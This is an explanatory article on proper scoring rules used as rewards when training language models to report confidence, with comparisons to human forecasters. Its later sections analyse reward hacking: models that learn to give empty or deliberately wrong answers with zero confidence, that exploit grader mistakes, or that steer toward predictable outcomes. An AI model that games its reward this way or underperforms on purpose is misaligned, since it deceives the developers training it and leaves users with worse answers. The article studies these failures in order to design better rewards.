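# Gaming of proper scoring rules when language models are trained by reinforcement learning to report confidence

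## Confidence reports, scoring rules and reinforcement learning

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster earns the best average score by stating the probability it really assigns to the event. The first such rules came from meteorology. Since the mid-2020s, researchers have also used them as rewards when training language models to give a confidence report with each answer, which states the probability that the answer is correct. Gaming means that training raises the model's score without making its confidence reports more honest, sometimes while making its answers worse. Weather forecasters have little opportunity for gaming, but language models have more because they also write the answers whose correctness they forecast, and because fallible programs read and grade their output.

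For example, a model might be asked in which year the Suez Canal opened. It writes some reasoning, then "1869" between answer tags and "0.7" between confidence tags. A short program, the extractor, reads out the string 1869 and the number 0.7. Another program, the grader, compares the string with a stored reference answer, finds a match and records the label 1. If the model had written 1896, the label would have been 0. A scoring rule then computes the reward from the confidence and the label alone, so the quality of the reasoning affects the reward only through those two numbers.

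Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models on this layout and added a passage between the answer and the confidence in which the model discusses what might be wrong with its solution. In one sample, the question asks for the nationality of the film actor Jacques Sernas, but the researchers had removed every paragraph that gave it. The model reasoned from the French and Italian films mentioned in the remaining text, answered "French" and reported a confidence of 0.4.

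### The Brier score and the log score

Let q be the reported confidence and z the grader's label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is (q − z)², and the reward is its negative, −(q − z)². The Suez response earns −(0.7 − 1)² = −0.09. A wrong answer with the same confidence would earn −0.49. The log reward is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which gives −0.36 and −1.20 for the same two answers. The rules differ most at the extremes, because the Brier reward never falls below −1 and the log reward has no lower bound. Under the log rule, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.999 earns −6.9, and one with a confidence of 1 earns minus infinity.

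Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They also warn that the sign convention varies across the literature. Many papers treat these scores as penalties, so that lower is better, and omit the minus signs from the formulas.

Why honesty pays takes only a little algebra. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, and suppose that p = 0.7. With probability 0.7 the label is 1 and the Brier reward is −(1 − q)². With probability 0.3 the label is 0 and the reward is −q². The average is

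−0.7(1 − q)² − 0.3q² = −0.21 − (q − 0.7)².

The last term is zero at q = 0.7 and lowers the reward at every other q, so 0.7 is the best report. Under the log score, the average reward is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q). Its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is positive below q = 0.7 and negative above it, so the best report is again 0.7.

| Reported confidence q | Average Brier reward when p = 0.7 | Average log reward when p = 0.7 |
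|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.64 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Both peaks are rather flat. Under the Brier score, a report that is off by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01 on average, which is a weak training signal.

A rule is proper if no report beats the true probability on average, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not penalize exaggeration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of zero–one loss, which depends only on whether the report fell on the right side of one half. When p = 0.7, reports of 0.7 and 1 do equally well under it. Other natural-looking rules are not proper at all, such as one where the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to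 whatever happened. An honest report of 0.7 then scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a false claim of certainty scores 0.7. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a similar example where exaggeration raises the average score from 0.54 to 0.7.

In practice, p behaves like a frequency, the share of correct answers among cases that the model cannot tell apart. If the model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, for example, that answer is already either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that the outcome is fixed once the model has produced its answer, but that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it.

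### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge confidence over many questions because a single report of 0.7 can't be marked right or wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about seven in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the reports into bins by confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of reports in it. The best possible ECE is zero.

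Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation. A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. For example, if it is right on 70% of questions and reports 0.7 confidence every time, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5.

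The average of a proper score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard decomposition of the expected penalty into three terms: miscalibration, which raises it; discrimination, which lowers it; and uncertainty, which measures how hard the forecasting problem is. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, or 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time.

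### Why a reward for correctness alone pays for guessing

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a program computes a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses with high rewards more probable. For mathematics and factual questions, the standard reward is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Training with this correctness-only reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

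The average reward for an answer is then p. Someone with a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly earns 0.05 on average by guessing and nothing by writing "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice, as it is at any chance above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The paper compares models to students who bluff in an exam. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The same incentive exists when developers compare finished models, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong.

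The correctness-only reward does not depend on the reported confidence q. A model earns the same reward for an answer whether it reports 0.1 or 1, so nothing in the reward corrects a bad report. Mehul Damani describes the effect on answers in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's account of the work: "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

In practice, the reported confidence skews high. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correctness. When they then asked the trained model for its confidence, nearly all its reports lay between 0.9 and 1. For example, it named the wrong person, with 100% confidence, when asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The model was right 63.0% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.37 and its AUROC was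 0.50, about what it would score by claiming certainty on every question.

The university account makes the stronger claim that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. Results on six datasets outside the training set support this claim, with average calibration error rising from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, closer to the model's inflated confidence reports. Correctness-only training therefore leaves overconfidence in place in both cases and seems to worsen it mainly where accuracy does not improve.

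### How GRPO uses a reward

Most of the work on confidence reports relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and that DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 32 in the work of Damani and colleagues), scores each one, and uses the group's average reward as a baseline. Training then makes responses that scored above the baseline more probable and those that scored below it less probable. GRPO thus avoids training the second large model that older methods use to estimate the baseline.

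Because only differences in reward within the group matter, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this happens under a correctness-only reward whenever all the responses succeed or all fail.

### The combined reward

Damani and colleagues proposed a small change, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They keep the point for a correct answer and add the Brier reward for the confidence report:

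reward = z − (q − z)².

The extreme cases show how it behaves.

| | Confidence q = 0 | Confidence q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer graded correct (z = 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Answer graded wrong (z = 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

A confident correct answer earns the maximum and a confident wrong answer the minimum. At a confidence of 0, correct and wrong answers both earn 0, because the penalty for giving a correct answer no confidence cancels the point for correctness. A model that always reports 0 therefore gains nothing from getting better at the questions, but it can earn more on average by raising its confidence in any answer that has some chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that when confidence is reported honestly, the answer most likely to be correct earns the most on average.

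Since z is always 0 or 1, z² equals z, and the reward simplifies to 2qz − q². *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same formula, up to a factor of 2, by imagining users with different tolerances for risk. For a user who wants an answer only if the confidence is at least t, Kalai and colleagues suggest awarding 1 point for a correct answer, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one and giving 0 for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile exactly when p exceeds t. Multiplying these scores by 1 − t keeps the penalty bounded, and an answer then scores z − t. A model that reports q answers every user whose threshold is below q, so averaging over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives qz − q²/2, half the RLCR reward. A model that overstates its confidence also answers users whose thresholds lie between p and q, and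 those answers lose points on average.

In GRPO, the combined reward distinguishes between responses that a correctness-only reward would score the same. Suppose a group has two correct answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.8 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.84, −0.64 and −0.04, with an average of 0.29. Training raises the probability of both correct responses, the more confident one by more, and pushes hardest against the confident wrong answer. A group of four wrong answers still provides a training signal as long as their confidences differ.

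On HotpotQA, the RLCR model of Damani and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness. Their accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). The RLCR model's AUROC was 0.69. On the six unfamiliar datasets, its calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-only model but still large. Later papers have also used RLCR's reward, correctness minus Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, combines it with confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

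### What the promise of honesty assumes

Proper scoring rules make honest reporting optimal for a forecaster who does not control the event and who maximises the expected score itself, rather than something related to it. This also requires that the outcome is recorded correctly and that the scorer reads the report as the forecaster meant it. Training a language model can break each of these assumptions.

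Dawid and Musio, in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), present scoring as a game in which the forecaster names a distribution and Nature then reveals the outcome. A weather forecaster cannot control the weather, but a language model reporting confidence in its own answer can make sure that the answer is wrong. If the reward contains only the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest value available. The uncertainty term in the decomposition, which a weather forecaster cannot change, also vanishes. Damani and colleagues tried such a reward on a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. The model came to produce empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration error was a perfect 0.00.

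Graders sometimes record the wrong outcome. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as a grader may sometimes accept a wrong bluff. A strict program can instead reject a correct answer. For example, the reference answer for Jacques Sernas was "Lithuanian-born French", so an exact string match rejects "French". Because the score depends only on the grader's label, the best report is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten and otherwise makes no mistakes, a model with p = 0.7 does best by reporting 0.63. Damani and colleagues found that noise in automatic checking could destabilise training on mathematics, and they restricted that training set to problems with numerical answers.

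The grader scores only the answer that an extractor takes from the model's text. One of the models that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics often reached the correct answer in its reasoning on questions from other fields, then put an unrelated number between the answer tags, and that number was scored. In such cases, any confidence the model had in the answer it had reasoned out was attached to the unrelated number instead. Adding one line to the instructions to warn against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy on the questions from other fields from 43.8% to 49.8%.

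Ordinary scoring rules assume that the forecaster maximises expected utility, with the score as the utility. This assumption is easy to overlook because it describes the forecaster and not the rule, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) states it explicitly. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that a rule can be proper for a forecaster who cares only about the average payment but not for one who dislikes risk. For example, suppose a forecaster receives 1 − (q − z)² and values money by its square root. When p = 0.7, this forecaster's best report is about 0.65. A model in training is not risk-averse in this way, but the algorithm can have a comparable effect. The original form of GRPO rescales the rewards within each group before using them, so training does not quite maximise the average score. Damani and colleagues left out one step of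 that rescaling, the division by the group's standard deviation, because they thought this might help the model learn from extreme miscalibrations.

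## How people respond to being scored, and how a trained model differs

Suppose someone earns the Brier reward for forecasting whether a rain gauge will record rain tomorrow, and believes the chance is 0.7. A dishonest forecaster could try to get a better score in three ways, and a proper scoring rule guards only against the first. The forecaster could misstate the belief, for example by reporting 0.9, change the event by seeding clouds, or change the measurement by reporting 1 and pouring a glass of water into the gauge.

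A language model can misstate its confidence, write a worse answer than it could, or produce text that causes the grader or extractor to record something false. Most research on people concerns misstated confidence. There is less evidence on the other two, and it comes mainly from forecasting contests and betting.

### Misstating the report

Most people start out overconfident, and feedback can correct this quickly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people complete 11 sessions of 200 probability assessments each, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) inferred from how quickly people improved that they had learned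 to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported.

A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports that reading. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 two-option questions, such as which of two cities has more people, to 12 untrained people, 15 people from the earlier training and 8 researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence. The untrained group's average confidence was 5.7 percentage points above its accuracy. The researchers overcorrected, and their average confidence was 6.8 points below their accuracy. The trained group was slightly underconfident and had the best calibration, but it adjusted to difficulty no better than the untrained group did. When accuracy was 10 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, the trained group's confidence was only about 3 points higher. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained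 group may just have been lucky to get a test about as hard as its training.

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), studied 70 Canadian analysts who took a commercial course lasting three to four hours. They conclude that the course lowered confidence across the board and did not make the analysts better at judging when they were right. It reduced their overconfidence on questions that asked for a range, but made them more underconfident on true-or-false questions, where they had been underconfident to begin with. Averaged over both kinds of question, overconfidence fell from 0.21 to 0.01, which overstates the improvement. Improvement on one task didn't predict improvement on the other (the correlation was −0.06 for miscalibration).

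Other training studies report gains but don't establish which mechanism produced them. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal found that calibration feedback helped people who made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, less than half an hour of training modestly improved the Brier scores of business students forecasting American football games.

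These participants moved their reports towards the truth rather than gaming the score, though mostly by the easiest route available. Economists have asked whether people report a probability truthfully when they already know it and a proper rule pays them for it. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, say 0.8, and asked them to report the chance of red. A report of q gave a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. This pays the Brier score as a chance of winning a fixed prize, so it rewards honesty even from people who dislike risk.

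Among the 60 students who saw these odds as they moved a slider, 41.5% of reports of the known probability were false, compared with 21.7% among 60 others who were told only that accurate reporting would maximise their chance of winning. Another group began without the odds and learned them from feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. False reports tended to be closer to one half, and one student explained that reporting 50% guarantees a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed this tendency. Danz and colleagues also tested the ordinary Brier score, paid in money, and again found more false reports when people could see the incentives (39.2% against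 25.6%).

The students who misreported lowered their own chance of winning, so they weren't gaming the rule. With a known probability of 0.8, reporting 0.8 wins 84% of the time, reporting 0.7 wins 83%, and reporting 0.5 wins 75%. Students may have hedged against the less likely urn, or failed to combine the two lotteries into one. Either way, people can misreport even when they see all of a proper rule's payoffs.

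Misstatement does pay when the reward is something other than the average of a proper score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found an example in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time that a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, which would close the question, and the question otherwise runs for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports r for two weeks and 0 afterwards earns on average

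−0.1(1 − r)² − 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

This is highest at r = 0.74. The honest report of 0.1 earns −0.081, and the false report of 0.74 earns −0.026. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts were too high in this way. They doubt that the forecasters did it consciously. Good Judgment told them it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during an earlier US government forecasting programme, where the other participants voted not to fix it.

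Prizes for rank have a similar effect. Suppose ten people forecast one coin toss and only the best score wins. If nine report 0.5, the tenth can report 1 and win outright half the time, though this lowers their average Brier reward from −0.25 to −0.5. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed in a theoretical model that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest in which one forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind every question, faced 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time after distorting two forecasts. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, honest skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones. The incentive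 to exaggerate weakens with more questions, because luck matters less. These results show which forecasts a contest rewards, but they are little help in estimating how many contestants exaggerate.

### Changing the event

A forecaster who can't influence an event can sometimes choose which events to be scored on. Someone with an average Brier reward of −0.16 can expect to lower that average by forecasting any event whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know the probability exactly. The best forecast for a fair coin earns −0.25. Sempere and Lawsen prove this in general, and note that such forecasters score best by skipping the uncertain questions on which a forecast might be most useful.

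People who answer questions and then rate their own answers have more control over the event being scored, which is whether the answer is right, and a few have used that control. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up study, a confidence of 0.5 was supposed to mean a pure guess, but when participants said 0.5 on easy questions, they were right about 60% of the time, so they knew more than they thought. Three of the eight researchers avoided this problem by answering blindly when they were unsure. One left the answer blank and let the computer fill it in, another always picked the first option, and the third settled on a constant response. Two of the trained participants also picked their answers strategically. Both groups had been told to be as well calibrated as possible, and answering blindly makes a report of 0.5 exactly right, although it also means getting fewer answers right. The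 Brier score would not have deterred them, because a report of 0.5 earns −0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong.

Exam candidates are in the same position, and marking schemes can allow for it. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a scheme in which students give each answer one of three levels of certainty. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks, and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6. The average marks for an answer with probability p of being correct are then p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6. The lowest level is best when p is below 2/3, the highest when p is above 0.8, and the middle one in between, so students have a reason to report their certainty honestly. They have no reason to spoil their answers, because a deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, while an honest guess at the lowest level earns p on average.

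People do perform badly on purpose when bets are large, as in match-fixing in sport. In the best-known case, Chicago White Sox players took gamblers' money to lose the 1919 World Series.

### Changing the measurement

No one in the studies above attacked the scoring itself, but the participants had almost no opportunity to do so. The students in Pittsburgh had a slider and no access to the urns, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took the correct answers from almanacs, which their participants couldn't change. The studies are therefore weak evidence that people who could tamper with the scoring would only shade their forecasts.

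Forecasting platforms offer more ways to game a score. On sites that score people relative to the crowd, a forecaster could create puppet accounts that make bad forecasts on the same questions, and so look better by comparison. Sempere and Lawsen describe this as a possibility and cite no case of it. They also describe fake polls aimed at PredictIt, a political betting site. After an outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's senator Debbie Stabenow, the price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A trader who sells before the election is paid according to the price, not the result, so moving the price is a way to tamper with the measurement. An academic who looked into the poll thought its makers mainly wanted to fool the press and secondarily to make a profit.

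A case from April 2026 is closer to the glass of water in the rain gauge. Polymarket, a prediction market, settled bets on the daily temperature in Paris using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. NDTV Profit's *Polymarket Trader Wins $37,000 After Unusual Paris Temperature Spike* reported that the station read about 18°C for most of 15 April, then jumped briefly to nearly 22°C. Minutes earlier, a trader had bet heavily against 18°C. A similar spike had occurred on 6 April, and nearby stations recorded neither. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint over suspected tampering with the sensor or its reporting system. *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (Allyn, 2026) covered the investigation that followed, when tampering was still only suspected.

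The case matters because weather is the textbook example of an event that forecasters can't control. Gil (2026) makes the same assumption about bettors in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co.*, which describes the weather markets on Kalshi, another prediction market. Those markets were on course for $1.1 billion of bets a year. But a weather bet pays out on a reading, and a single sensor is much easier to influence than the actual temperature of Paris.

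One suspected case and some fake polls limit the claim, but they don't show that attacks on scoring are common. Nobody can estimate the true frequency from known cases, since the Paris spikes stood out only because other stations disagreed and the bets were so well timed. There is too little evidence to apply the claim to people in general, but it probably holds for classrooms and hobby forecasting sites, where there is little to win. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that misleading information was not yet an urgent problem on forecasting platforms because the contests were still small.

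### What differs for a model

The most obvious difference between people and a trained model is the number of scored trials. Reporting 0.8 when p = 0.7 lowers the average Brier reward by only 0.01, and it takes about 340 answers for that loss to reach twice its standard error. The students in the urn experiment made 30 reports each, so they had little chance of noticing such a difference from experience. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's most heavily trained participants made 2,200. A model trained with 32 responses to each question passes 2,200 after 69 questions, and training runs use thousands of questions. Advantages too small for a person to notice can therefore accumulate during training.

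A model doesn't need to notice a loophole in the scoring rule to exploit it, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores well within its group. Suppose the reward is the Brier score alone, and most responses to a hard question give a serious answer with an honest confidence of 0.3. One response happens to trail off into nonsense and gives a confidence of 0. It outscores the rest, so training makes responses like it more likely. Repeated over many questions, this is enough to produce the empty answers that Damani and colleagues observed, without any intention to cheat.

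Something similar happens among people, but more slowly. Sempere and Lawsen list three ways a flawed score can distort forecasts. Forecasters may exploit it knowingly, they may treat it as feedback and learn from it, or those whose habits happen to suit the score may rank highest. Only the first requires intent. They also note that platforms merely offer incentives to forecasters who already have their own aims, whereas reinforcement learning shapes the learner itself.

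Those aims often give people a reason to be honest. In the urn experiment, nearly four in five reports were truthful when the students knew nothing about how the payment worked. Forecasters on Metaculus, another public site, disapprove of people who pursue their own score at the expense of others, and someone who tampers with an airport sensor risks prison. Outside stakes can also discourage honesty, as when intelligence analysts hedge their assessments to avoid blame. A model may start with honest habits from earlier training, and developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. But if a dishonest response earns more, the reward works against those habits, and it includes nothing comparable to a reputation or a criminal record unless the developers add it.

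The model's control over its answer probably matters most. It can spoil an answer with a few wrong words, and the only penalty is any reward it loses. This makes the model more like the exam candidate than the meteorologist, and most of the theory of scoring rules was written with the meteorologist in mind.

It is largely true that people do all of this too once the incentives are strong enough. The White Sox players controlled the event they were paid to lose, and the researchers who answered blindly had no money at stake. Gaming is therefore not peculiar to machines, and honest behaviour in low-stakes experiments is poor evidence of what people or models would do under a stronger incentive.

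But a trained model can respond to smaller incentives than most people do. A person weighs the gain against the effort, the shame and the chance of getting caught, so most people stay honest when the gain is small. Training involves no such comparison, so it can reinforce a response with an average advantage of only a hundredth of a point, provided that the model sometimes produces it. That condition makes elaborate attacks less likely, because a model that never happens to take the necessary steps can't be rewarded for them. It does little to stop a model from learning to give wrong answers with low confidence, because an ordinary model will produce some by accident.

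## When a wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting an event's true probability gives the highest expected score for that event. Properness doesn't determine how the scores for different events compare. This matters because a language model is scored on whether its own answer is correct, so it chooses the event when it chooses the answer. It can give its best attempt, which is correct with probability p, or write nonsense, which is almost certainly wrong. If an honest confidence report earns more on average for the nonsense than for the attempt, the reward favours nonsense. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking, and includes refusals to answer if the grader counts them as wrong.

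### Predictable events earn more

Suppose that the reward is the Brier score alone and that the model reports honestly, so q = p. It earns −(1 − p)² with probability p and −p² with probability 1 − p, which averages

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p).

Under the log score, an honest report averages p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is minus the entropy of the event, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is. Both averages are lowest at p = 0.5, where they are −0.25 and −0.69, and both rise to 0 as the event becomes certain to happen or not to happen.

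An answer that is sure to be right therefore earns the same score as one that is sure to be wrong, but a model can always give a wrong one. If it can't be sure who won an oceanography prize in 2018, it can write "banana", report a confidence of 0 and earn 0. Even an attempt with a 99% chance of being right earns less, averaging −0.01 under the Brier score and −0.06 under the log score. The "banana" response isn't dishonest, since the answer is wrong and the reported confidence is accurate.

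### Forecasters who can influence the outcome

The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that this situation does not arise. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points to a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event.

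Prediction markets gave researchers a practical reason to drop the assumption that forecasters cannot affect the outcome. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, considered a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which may reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch, which may reward sabotage. They worked out which proper scoring rules never reward actions that the person paying would not want. In the worst case, the cost of this protection, relative to an unprotected mechanism, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Developers who train models do not have this problem, because they do not pay the reward in money.

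Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts that change the outcome just by being published. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. Under the formula used for readers' reactions, the only honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because each brings about the probability it states. These earn average Brier scores of −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. A forecast of 1 raises the actual chance of a run to 0.946 and earns −0.054, which is better than all three, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would announce that a run was certain.

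Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, in which the best-scoring forecast is not honest although an honest one exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, such cases are the norm. The model that writes "banana" is slightly different, because it influences the event through its answer and then forecasts the event accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider it undesirable to give forecasters an incentive to make outcomes more predictable, even if the forecasts are roughly accurate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating yes-or-no events, and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter them.

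A forecaster who advises on a decision can steer it towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks the first action and the forecaster scores −0.25 on average. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and the true 25% for the second, the decision-maker picks the second and the average score rises to −0.19. The false forecast isn't penalised because nobody tries the first action.

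Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* removes this incentive by having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. An easier event helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering towards it. GRPO also compares responses with one another, but it does not remove the incentive, because each response is scored on its own answer. A response with a surely wrong answer therefore has an easier event to predict than its rivals do.

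A more relevant solution for language models is to pay the adviser partly by results. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask which rules lead an adviser to reveal both the best action and an honest prediction of what it will achieve. A language model is in a similar position, with its answer as the recommended action. Boeken and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with showing that paying the adviser whatever the decision-maker gains is a proper rule. It is not strictly proper because, as with the correctness-only reward, the adviser can report inaccurate probabilities without losing pay as long as the decision-maker still picks the best action.

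Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a strictly proper score, scaled down so that it can never outweigh the difference in expected gain between two actions. The combined reward has the same structure, with correctness as the gain. Their guarantee requires a known minimum difference in expected gain between any two actions, which would be a problem for a model choosing between two answers that are almost equally likely to be right. But the model does not need this minimum, because correctness is both its gain and the event it forecasts.

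### The best-effort condition

Damani and colleagues prove how large the reward for correctness has to be. Write the scoring rule as a loss S(q, z), so that lower is better, and let the reward be λz − S(q, z). The term λz does not depend on the reported confidence, so an honest report is still the best one. It earns, on average,

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

W is the highest expected reward a model can get from an answer that is correct with probability p. The best-effort condition is that W never falls as p rises, so a model can never raise this maximum by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct.

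Suppose that the model improves and p rises by a small amount d. In a share d of cases, a wrong answer becomes a correct one, which changes the reward by λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). The model also raises its confidence report to match, but that adds almost nothing, because the old report was at the peak of its reward curve and the curve is flat there. The slope of W is therefore

W′(p) = λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0),

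and the best-effort condition becomes

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

A correct answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one given with the same confidence. This condition is hardest to meet at low confidence, where a correct answer is unexpected and the scoring term penalises it more than a wrong one.

The published proof contains two errors, but the theorem still holds because the second-to-last line and the condition that Damani and colleagues state are both correct. The last line gives the derivative as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), which omits λ and reverses the signs. The definition of W adds (1 − p)S(p, 0) instead of subtracting it.

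For the Brier score, the left side of the condition is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which has a maximum of 1 at p = 0. The RLCR reward has λ = 1, so it just meets the condition.

### Three rewards with the same weight on correctness

With λ = 1, the Brier score gives W(p) = p − p(1 − p) = p². If the Brier term counts double, W(p) = p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). With the log score, W(p) is p minus the entropy. Giving up, which means submitting an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, earns 0 in all three cases.

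| | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and doubled Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, p = 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Honest attempt, p = 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving up earns more when p is below | never | 0.5 | 0.648 |
| W rises with p only when p is above | 0 | 0.25 | 0.269 |

The fourth row shows the giving-up threshold, the value of p below which a wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns more than an honest attempt. Under the log version, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns more by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues calculate the same two thresholds and conclude that the doubled Brier reward is less prone to hacking than the log version.

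The last row gives the point where W stops falling and starts to rise. Between that point and the giving-up threshold, a slightly better answer earns slightly more, but nonsense still earns more than both the original answer and the improved one. This happens, for example, with the doubled Brier reward at p = 0.4.

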